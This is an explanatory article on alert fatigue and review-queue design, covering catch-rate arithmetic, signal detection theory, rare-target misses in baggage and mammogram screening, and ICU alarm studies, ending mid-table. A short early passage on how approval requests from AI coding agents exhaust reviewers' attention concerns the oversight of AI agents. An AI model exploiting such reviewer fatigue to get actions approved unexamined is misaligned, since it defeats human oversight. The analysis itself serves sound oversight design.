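# Alert fatigue and queue triage in human review of automated systems: how ranking and batching change what reviewers catch

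## How a review queue works and how its catch rate is measured

Many automated systems pass doubtful cases to a person. Airport scanners mark bags for a second look, heart monitors sound alarms for nurses, prescribing software warns doctors about drug combinations, and AI coding agents (programs that write and run code with little supervision) ask permission before they run a command. Each item that a system puts before a person is an alert, and the alerts waiting for a decision form a review queue. The queue is meant to stop harm, so its most important measure is its catch rate, the share of harmful items that someone stops. Medical statisticians call this sensitivity, specialists in document search call it recall, and psychologists call it the hit rate.

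Alert fatigue is a fall in attention or response among reviewers who have seen many alerts that needed no action. It is one of several possible causes of missed harm, though people often blame it. Some of the other causes would let harm through even if every reviewer were fresh.

### Four steps from flag to action

Take one harmful item, say a login by an intruder among a company's thousands of ordinary logins. The system must flag it. A reviewer must reach the alert before time runs out, recognise it as harmful, and then do something about it, such as blocking the account. Suppose the system flags 90% of harmful items, reviewers reach 80% of the flagged ones, recognise 70% of those they reach and act on 95% of those they recognise. The overall catch rate is the product:

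0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48

More than half of the harmful items go uncaught, although every step succeeds at least 70% of the time. The rates can be multiplied because each is a share of the harmful items that the previous step passed on. A perfect detector would raise the overall catch rate only to 0.53, while raising recognition from 70% to 90% would raise it to 0.62.

Improving one step can also make another worse. Suppose an engineer lowers the detector's threshold until it flags 99% of harmful items, and the queue doubles in length. If the same staff work through it in no particular order, the share they reach drops from 80% to 40%, and the overall catch rate drops to 0.26. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a model of this kind for coding agents, in which every approval request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve without looking.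 In the model, a guard that asks more often can be less safe, and the safest guard doesn't ask about everything. No human reviewers took part, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in practice.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, survey research on the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They define a measure for the reaching step, the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of all alerts on which no analyst ever makes a decision. The more useful number is the share of *harmful* alerts that nobody reaches. The two match if the order of the queue is unrelated to harm, but with a good ranking, analysts could leave half the queue untouched and still reach nearly all of the harmful alerts.

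### Why most alerts are false

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of items that are truly harmful, and in most of these settings it is tiny. Suppose 10 items in 10,000 are harmful, and the detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It then raises 9 true alerts and about 499 false ones. Of some 508 alerts, fewer than 2 in 100 are real. In general, if *p* is the prevalence before detection, *D* the share of harmful items that the detector flags and *F* the share of harmless items that it flags, then

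precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

where precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. When *p* is very small, *F* governs the result almost alone. The detector in the example has still done useful work, since prevalence is 18 times higher in the queue than in the raw stream. The reviewer, though, sees only the queue, and there nearly everything is harmless.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the classic version of this calculation for computer security. It imagines a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. If a detector flags all of those and 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records,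 only about 2% are real. Axelsson assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, and he believed, but did not show, that an officer facing such odds would soon learn to ignore all alarms. The arithmetic has held up, however. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were traced to true attacks.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The detector in the worked example classifies 95% of the 10,000 items correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about reviewing AI agents, where most actions are benign and whether people can use the queue at all depends on the number of false positives.

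Sources on this subject use "false alarm rate" in two senses. It can mean the share of harmless items that a person or system wrongly calls harmful, which is 5% for the detector above. It can also mean the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, which is 98% for the same detector on the same day. The clearest names are false-alarm rate for the 5% and false-alert share for the 98%. When Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, write that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, they mean the share of alerts. Axelsson defines the term as a share of harmless events, but a page later uses it for a share of alerts, in the phrase "a 50% false alarm rate" among 100 alarms. Weather forecasters have also confused the two. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave a false alarm rate of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that no tornado followed about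 three in four warnings. A published correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), said that "ratio" was the right word and found that 10 of 26 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals had not used the terms consistently with their accepted definitions.

### Ability and strictness

Once a reviewer opens an alert, the outcome depends on how well she can tell harmful from harmless and on how much evidence she demands before she calls something harmful. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the limits of the senses, measures the two separately. Imagine that every alert leaves the reviewer with an impression of danger of some strength. Impressions from harmless alerts scatter in a bell curve around a low average, those from harmful alerts scatter around a higher one, and the curves overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard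 deviations, is her discriminability, or d-prime (*d′*). The point on the scale above which she answers "harmful" is her decision criterion (*c*), measured here from the midpoint between the averages. Then

catch rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

With a d-prime of 2 and a neutral criterion (*c* = 0), the reviewer catches 84% of harmful alerts and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. If her criterion becomes stricter by 0.5, she catches 69% and wrongly flags 7%. Her miss rate nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%, although her ability to tell harmful alerts from harmless ones hasn't changed.

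A real loss of ability can produce the same catch rate. If her d-prime fell to 1 and her criterion stayed neutral, she would again catch 69%, but her false alarms would rise to 31%. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) uses this difference to criticize attention research, arguing that a falling catch rate alone cannot show whether people have become worse at detecting targets or now require more evidence before reporting one. To tell which, researchers have to check whether false alarms rose or fell. That check fails if false alarms were near zero to begin with, because they have no room to fall. Many experiments on rare targets have this problem, and presumably so do many workplaces where reviewers hardly ever escalate anything.

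A strict criterion can make sense for the reviewer. In the queue of 508 alerts, the stricter reviewer follows up about 33 harmless alerts instead of 79, but misses one or two more harmful ones. A reviewer who considered a miss no worse than a false alarm should in theory be much stricter still. With 9 harmful alerts in 508 and a d-prime of 2, her best criterion is about 2, which catches 16% of the harmful alerts. The usual argument against being this strict is that a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but a reviewer feels that difference only if she learns of her misses.

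### Alert fatigue and its neighbours

Researchers use "alert fatigue", or "alarm fatigue" in hospitals, to mean much more than a fall in response after many needless alerts. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no full definition. The working definition they assembled includes sensory overload and emotional strain as well as slower or weaker responses. They counted 27 ways of measuring the condition, 16 of them questionnaires and scales. It is useful to know how worn down nurses feel, but that doesn't measure how many emergencies they miss. Ndichu and colleagues say that alert fatigue emerges when the uninvestigated rate, the analysts' false-alarm rate or the drop in their accuracy over a shift exceeds what a site will tolerate. This definition is measurable, but an attentive team that is too small would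 also meet it by leaving too many alerts uninvestigated.

Even in its narrow sense, "alert fatigue" covers two mechanisms. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload from desensitization. In overload, people get too many uninformative alerts to sort good from bad, so clinicians should accept fewer alerts when more arrive per visit. In desensitization, the same alert loses its force with repetition, so acceptance of a new alert should peak after its launch and then fall. In the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any one of them, while acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over time. That favours overload, though the comparison is between clinicians who may have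 differed in other ways, and the paper cites an earlier study in which response to a trial-recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Several other effects look like alert fatigue from the outside.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection with time on task, and it can occur without false alerts. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 laboratory studies, people watched for rare jumps of a clock hand and detected fewer as the watch went on. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the debate since the 1960s over whether watchers lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, or both. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still call the decline robust and its explanation unsettled.

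The low-prevalence effect is the rise in misses when harmful items become rare, even though each is no harder to see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which rarity alone increased miss rates from 10% to 30–40%, mainly because people raised their threshold for calling an item harmful. They describe a second threshold, which is how long a person will search before giving up and answering "nothing there". People who get feedback after each item and repeatedly hear that "harmless" was correct tend to raise the first threshold.

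Distrust is a judgement about a particular alarm. Engineers usually set thresholds low to avoid missing anything, which produces many false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators then trust the alarm less and answer it more slowly and less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. The evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warning sounds in both a high-reliability and a low-reliability condition, and it cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often whatever the level of false alarms. People can also dismiss alerts without being tired of them. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said there was no fatigue because staff did not rely on the alerts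 in the first place.

Automation bias is the opposite problem, the use of a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from earlier research. It leads to omission errors, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong instruction. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation increases the bias, whereas distrust ought to shrink as an alarm improves.

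Plain lack of time needs no psychology.

| Effect | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Two groups get the same queue today; the group that had more needless alerts in past weeks responds less, even at the start of a shift |
| Vigilance decrement | The catch rate falls within a shift and recovers after a break, whatever the reviewers' history with alerts |
| Low-prevalence effect | Misses rise and false alarms fall when harm becomes rarer, with d-prime unchanged |
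| Distrust | Reviewers ignore one unreliable alarm while they answer a reliable one in the same hour |
| Lack of time | Untouched alerts pile up, reviewers judge the opened ones normally, and extra staff close the gap |
| Automation bias | Reversing the machine's label on an identical item reverses the reviewer's decision |

Alert fatigue and the low-prevalence effect are the hardest pair to distinguish in a queue, because adding false alerts to a fixed number of true ones both gives reviewers more alerts and lowers the prevalence of true ones. A clean test would keep prevalence constant and change the volume, for instance by comparing 1 true alert in 50 with 10 in 500. Most field data don't allow that comparison, so when reviewers respond less after false alerts increase, fatigue, rarity and distrust usually explain the drop equally well.

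### What a queue designer can change

Nobody who runs a queue can do much about how rare harm is. Five other things are open to choice:

- The order in which alerts appear. Risk ranking, which puts the highest estimated danger first, mostly affects whether reviewers reach a harmful item in time. It also makes harm common at the top of the list and rarer still at the bottom.
- Labels such as "high risk", a numerical score or a written explanation. These work on recognition, for good or ill, because they can shift the reviewer's criterion and invite automation bias.
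- A cut-off, the score or rank below which the system closes items with no human review. For a harmful item below the line the reaching step is zero, and the product is zero with it.
- Grouping. The system can merge related alerts into one case, or reviewers can take several items together (batching). Either saves time, and a merged case may show a pattern that no single alert reveals, but one harmful item can also hide in a harmless-looking group.
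- Bulk actions, in which one click approves or dismisses many items. Here a reviewer may act on things that he never opened.

A low score can also influence people when there is no cut-off. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, describes a tendency to treat a low-risk score or the absence of an alert as reassurance. Ranking a queue therefore often labels the items as well as ordering them, because a reviewer who knows that the list runs from worst to best can read an item's position as a verdict on it.

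### Three ways to measure the catch rate, and one that fails

Catch rates are hard to measure because nobody knows which of the dismissed alerts were harmful. One solution is for a manager to add known harmful cases, called seeded items, to the queue. The share that reviewers catch estimates the later steps of the product. This method is quick, and the seeds are certain to be harmful. But it measures how often the detector misses harm only if the seeds go in before the detector, and it works only if they resemble real harmful cases. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeds, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Seeding can also bias the estimate by making harmful cases more common. Adding 20 seeds to the queue of 508 would triple the prevalence, from 1.8% to 5.5%, and if rarity causes misses, reviewers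 will do better during the test than on an ordinary day.

Expert re-review estimates the catch rate without changing the queue. Specialists re-examine a sample of past decisions, with more time and without seeing the original verdicts, and count the harmful items that reviewers dismissed. This uses real cases, but experts disagree and make mistakes, and the samples must be very large because harmful items are rare. If 3 harmful alerts remain among 470 dismissed ones, a random sample of 100 contains none of them about half the time. The same reasoning applies to searching for harmful items ranked below the review cut-off, a problem that lawyers who review documents have worked out in the most detail.

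Of these measures, only later outcomes, such as a confirmed breach or a cancer that appears within two years, can cover all four steps in real conditions, because they include items the system never flagged. However, they arrive late, and some harm is never discovered. Successful reviews also need careful counting, because a reviewer who blocks an attack or changes a prescription prevents the event that would have proved the alert right.

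Organisations most often have ready access to the approval rate or the override rate, where an override means dismissing an alert and going ahead with the action it warned about. Ancker and colleagues report that clinicians override 49–96% of alerts, and that overrides are frequently justified, though some have led to serious harm, including deaths. The override rate is a poor measure of review quality. In the worked queue, a perfect reviewer, who catches all 9 true alerts and dismisses every false one, has an override rate of 98.2%, close to the 100% of a reviewer who dismisses everything unread. A lower override rate is not a reliable sign of quality either, because following wrong advice also lowers it.

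## Airport baggage: what happens when dangerous items are rare

Nobody knows how many dangerous bags get through a real checkpoint, but in an experiment the researcher decides which bags hold a weapon, so she can count every miss and make weapons rarer without changing the rest of the task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner did this with a simulated baggage task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). Volunteers looked at overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background and reported whether they could see a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota's *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). If the volunteers could still tell tools from clutter equally well, the fall in the catch rate from 93% to 70% means their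 criterion became stricter by about 0.95, nearly twice the shift in the earlier worked example.

Wandering attention may not explain why screeners miss rare items. The classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared briefly and then vanished. A screener's image stays in view until she moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out, so she can still find the target after a brief lapse.

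### Professionals, and items rarer than 1%

Training does not seem to remove the effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites a 2013 experiment in which newly trained US Transportation Security Administration officers also missed rare threats in simulated screening.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of an urban hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in the clinic than in the session. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite the study for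 a miss rate as high as 30%. The Evans study is stronger evidence than a simulation because the cases were identical and the clinical readings were real. However, a dedicated session differs from a working day in more than prevalence, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

Peltier and Becker also cite a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure isn't based on a comparison with common targets, so it can't show how much rarity contributed.

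At least one medical experiment failed to find the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) found that even novices did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones. They suggest that their task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind.

Laboratory studies have too few trials to measure catch rates when targets appear in less than 1% of images. At the prevalence of breast cancer, about 0.3%, a volunteer would have to look at several thousand images before anyone could estimate her catch rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) instead used records from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of bags. The records covered more than 20 million searches, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). Of the 78 forbidden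 items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

The rare and common items in the game were different objects, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise, and players had fewer chances to learn what they looked like. But a gap of 65 points is hard to explain by an unlucky choice of objects. People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of item turns up. A screener who finds forbidden liquids all day may still be searching for explosives at a prevalence close to zero.

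### The 2026 meta-analysis

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each of which set a low prevalence (1–30%) against a medium one (40–60%). They converted every result into Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the two conditions divided by the spread between participants, with a correction for small samples. For the criterion the average was *g* = −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The minus sign means that people were stricter when targets were rare. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person in the low-prevalence condition demanded more evidence than about 96% of people in the medium-prevalence one. (This is a different unit from the 0.95 above, which measures the criterion on the scale of the evidence itself.)

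For discriminability, the average was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so the pooled data show no reliable change. Particular tasks may differ, though. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite studies in which discriminability (d-prime) fell as prevalence fell, among baggage screeners and among cytologists, who look for cervical cancer in cell samples. Because these are professional tasks, it would be rash to assume that strictness is real screeners' only problem.

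The criterion shift was 0.054 larger for each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions. At that rate, a cut from 50% to 2% should produce a shift about 1.2 larger than a cut from 50% to 25%. Expertise, image type and time limits made no reliable difference to the shift.

The exact size of the average is uncertain. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when journals reject small studies with dull results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks explain the pattern better, and they argue that unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the effect. They seem right about its direction, since the interval in which they expect future studies to fall (−3.50 to −0.10) is entirely below zero, but the figure of 1.80 may well be too high. They were also able to get usable data for fewer than half of the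 roughly 140 eligible comparisons they found.

For airports, the larger gap in the evidence is at very low prevalence. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. If the relation stayed linear, a drop from 1% to 0.15% would barely move the criterion, because it is less than one percentage point. Yet the game players' catch rate fell sharply in this range. Either the relation steepens at very low prevalence, or something other than the criterion, such as a fading memory of what the item looks like, lowers the catch rate.

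### When to call a target and when to stop looking

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed the leading model in 2010. In their model, the searcher examines one object after another until she finds a target or gives up. When targets become rare, she needs more evidence to identify an object as a target (her identification threshold rises) and gives up sooner (her quitting threshold falls).

The two changes produce different kinds of misses. With a strict identification threshold, a screener looks at a gun and lets it through. If her quitting threshold is low, she stops searching before she looks at the gun, so being more suspicious of the objects she does examine would not help.

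Eye tracking can distinguish targets that searchers never looked at from targets they looked at but failed to recognize. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched displays of 24 letters for a rare T or O. Without any aid, they missed 32% of the targets. They missed 17.8% of all targets without ever looking at them, which accounts for more than half of the misses. The experiment did not test unaided search for common targets, so it does not show how many of these misses were due to rarity.

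The model does not fit every result. It implies that people search longer before answering "no" when targets are common. Chen and Howe found this in a search for letters but not in a search for simulated tumours.

### When rarity widens a category

Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found something close to the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. As Caruso and colleagues describe the study, volunteers sorted items one at a time into categories that shade into each other, as purple shades into blue. When the researchers made one category rarer, the volunteers began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. In signal detection terms, their criterion became more lenient.

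The volunteers got no feedback, which appears to explain much of the result. In sorting tasks run by Lyu and colleagues (2021), people widened the rare category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they did. Someone who answers "no" fifty times in a row without feedback may start to wonder whether her idea of the target is too narrow. Being told each time that she was right removes that doubt and shows her how rare targets are.

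The results are somewhat different when people search for an object in a cluttered image. In the meta-analysis, feedback after every trial was associated with a criterion shift 0.97 larger than with no feedback, though the confidence interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). In recent experiments on road hazards and on identifying cancerous blood cells, removing the feedback eliminated the low-prevalence effect but did not reliably reverse it. The blood-cell result held for both experts and novices. Performance summaries after each block of trials made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

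Search seldom produces the widening, probably because a gun has a fairly fixed definition. Reviewers who look for "suspicious behaviour" or "offensive content" have a task more like that of Levari's volunteers, so they could raise more false alarms, rather than miss more targets, when targets are rare and they get no feedback.

### Slower answers, second searchers and incentives

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many of the misses happened because people who repeatedly press "no" get fast at it and sometimes press it even though they have seen the target. When volunteers could correct their last answer, they caught these mistakes. This explanation fits easy searches, but in harder ones, including X-rays of luggage, researchers kept finding high miss rates even when people could correct themselves or had to wait before they answered.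 So a forced pause at a checkpoint would lengthen the line and probably catch few additional weapons. Becker and colleagues list two related methods that also failed: showing the two halves of the display one after the other, and using an eye tracker to tell people which areas they had not yet looked at.

Two screeners' misses aren't independent, so adding a second screener helps less than it would if they were. With independent misses, two screeners who each miss 30% of weapons would both miss only 9%. But in experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, a pair missed no fewer targets than its better member would have missed alone, according to Chen and Howe, because a target that one person missed tended to escape the other too. Kunar and colleagues did find fewer misses with double reading in a simulated mammogram task in 2021. Becker and colleagues, like Chen and Howe, count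 the 2007 work as a failure of double reading, while Kunar and colleagues count it as a success.

Pairing screeners increases false alarms as well as wage costs. If either screener can stop a bag, and each wrongly stops 5% of harmless bags, together they could stop almost 10%. Having a third person settle disagreements lowers that rate but requires more labour. Alternatively, each searcher can look for a different type of target. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which this significantly reduced misses.

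Since feedback teaches people how rare targets are, some researchers have falsified it. On 20% of the trials where volunteers correctly answered "no", Schwark and colleagues (2012) told them they had missed a target. The volunteers then caught more targets but also raised more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues gave 60 volunteers 500 mammograms, of which 4% contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, by 1.6 standard deviations, but raised more false alarms, by 1.3. Their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. A flattering message had no effect. Invented figures for both kinds of error, meant to reduce both, increased false alarms and did not reduce misses.

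An employer could hardly keep up such a deception for long. Stressing why the task matters is an honest alternative, and it reduced misses when Kunar and colleagues tried it with mammograms. Having people sign a pledge to do their best helped only when they were searching for letters.

Rewards act on the criterion more directly. At 1% prevalence, a neutral criterion is the best policy only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and nothing in a screener's ordinary day makes misses feel that serious. Navalpakkam and colleagues found that volunteers missed fewer rare targets when they were rewarded for correct answers and penalised for misses. Two other groups got contradictory results. Hadjipanayi and colleagues asked online volunteers to look for three possible targets and paid them in points towards a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and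 missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same, but prevalence still had more influence than reward. In theory, a bonus for catches alone should also increase false alarms, because it makes "yes" a more attractive answer for every bag.

Employers could also select people who search well. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on a search task in which targets appeared in 10% of trials. Five measures together explained more than half of the differences in accuracy: visual memory, attentional control, vigilance, introversion and skill at the same search when targets were common. These measures predicted more catches without more false alarms, apparently because most of them were associated with searching longer before giving up. Peltier and Becker call the work largely exploratory, and the measures may predict accuracy less well in a new group of people.

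Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people which object most resembled the target, rather than whether a target was present. People then frequently picked the target when there was one. At a checkpoint, this method would flag something in every bag. When Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen object was a target, the effect returned. Rarity thus seems to reduce people's willingness to say a target is present more than their ability to rank objects by suspicion.

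### Adding targets to the queue

If rarity causes the misses, adding fake targets should reduce them. In the 2007 experiments, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1%.

The same set of experiments tested bursts of frequent targets. Volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a weapon, and got no feedback. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a weapon, and told volunteers after each of those images whether they had been right. The miss rate for the rare weapons then fell to the rate for the frequent ones. But volunteers also raised more false alarms, their d-prime stayed about the same, and they had 40% more images to search. In later tests, baggage screeners and cytologists also adopted a more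 lenient criterion, but d-prime rose in both groups, so professionals may gain something that volunteers don't. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

Becker and colleagues instead scattered the fake targets one at a time through the task and called them probe trials. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target to 250 ordinary displays raised the catch rate on the ordinary displays about as much as a burst did. In two later experiments, the share of real targets caught rose from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms did not increase in any of the experiments.

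That last result is weaker than it looks. False alarms were around 2% or lower in most conditions, which made any drawback hard to detect, and Becker and colleagues say they could not calculate d-prime or the criterion in the usual way. Eye tracking supports their view that probes direct attention towards objects that look like the probed target. That view also explains the method's main weakness. When students searched for both T and O and every probe was a T, they got no better at finding an O, and when every probe was an O, they got no better at finding a T. The method also needs many fakes. In the experiments with two targets, the probes raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. To bring real baggage even to 25%, about one image in four would have to be fake.

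Chen and Howe tested whether inserted targets could replace a second reader. At Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reads it when they disagree. In Chen and Howe's alternative, one person read each image, and the time saved went to catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. Adding about seven catch trials for every ten real images raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. Readers knew about the catch trials and got feedback on them. A reviewer checked each image that a reader flagged, and a second reviewer checked any that the first rejected.

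In a search for letters, the catch trials probably increased both catches (the odds were about 9 to 1) and false alarms (6 to 1). The evidence for better discriminability was weak. In a search for simulated tumours, catches again probably rose, but false alarms nearly tripled, from roughly 7% to about 20% of harmless images, and discriminability was no better than with double screening. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial but advised against one. Only 14 students served as first readers in each experiment, so the experiments could have been too small to detect a modest gain in discriminability.

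Many countries already require airports to use threat image projection, which adds a fake image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a traveller's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that the image was fake. Supervisors use the results to monitor individual screeners, and those whose monthly scores fall below the standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot weigh the size of the gain against the added false alarms.

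The probe experiments suggest how the scores could mislead. If screeners get better at finding only the kinds of threat in the image library, their scores will rise but their catch rate for an unfamiliar bomb will not. A varied library should reduce this risk, but each kind of threat would then appear less often, and in the probe experiments the benefit shrank as matching probes became rarer. Becker and colleagues consider it an open question whether people generalise from guns and knives to weapons as a class.

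### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

The 30% miss rate is not an estimate of how many weapons pass through airports. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with feedback after every trial may overstate the effect for workplaces without it. A screener who clears a bag hardly ever learns what was in it, and neither does an analyst who closes a rare malicious email as harmless. The main exception at the checkpoint is the projected threat, where the screener learns from feedback that threats do turn up. But Evans and colleagues found a large effect in a clinical study of ordinary work, where radiologists aren't told after each mammogram whether they were right. Scarce feedback probably reduces the effect at checkpoints without eliminating it.

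Other differences make misses more likely. Real threats are much rarer than the 2–5% used in a typical experiment. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats in X-Ray Baggage* that screeners often take only about six seconds per image, with a line of anxious passengers waiting. That leaves little time to be thorough, even for a screener with a high quitting threshold.

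Unlike participants in most of the experiments, an airport screener can reject a bag without being sure she has seen a weapon, if the objects in it overlap too much for her to rule one out. A colleague then usually searches the bag by hand, so a false alarm causes a few minutes of delay, whereas in breast screening it can lead to further tests and frighten the patient. Remedies that catch more weapons but raise more false alarms, such as bursts, may therefore be worthwhile at an airport, even though Chen and Howe were right to reject a similar trade-off for mammograms.

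## Hospital bedside alarms: what repeated false alarms do to response

A false alarm on a hospital ward can take a nurse away from a patient she is treating, and the same monitor may sound again before she gets back. Unlike a baggage screener, who must look at every image, she decides whether to respond to each alarm and how soon. Response time therefore counts towards the catch rate, because a nurse who reaches a patient ten minutes after his heart stops has in effect missed the emergency.

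### The load in five intensive care units

Bedside monitors measure heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or their software detects an abnormal rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

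Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. The false share was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, 67% for asystole, in which the heart stops, and 97% for one type of slow rhythm. One patient strongly affected the overall figure, because a weak signal in some of that patient's electrode readings helped produce 45% of the alarms checked.

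Many true alarms needed no action either. The team found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode automatically. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Poor settings added to the number of alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat at an average rate just above the alarm limit of 130 beats a minute, and nobody changed the limit. Over six days, this patient's monitor raised more than 30,000 alarms for the irregular rhythm and the high rate. Both kinds were audible by default, so this patient alone probably accounted for about 8% of all audible alarms in the five units that month.

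### Nurses on film

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not time responses. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied whether such a load slows nurses down in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They put up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and either led staff to intervene or consult a colleague, or should have. By this standard, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' condition were non-actionable in intensive care, and 99.0% were on the ward.

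They then looked at alarms that could have meant danger and sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door, and counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within (minutes) | 90% answered within (minutes) | Modelled response time (minutes) |
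|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
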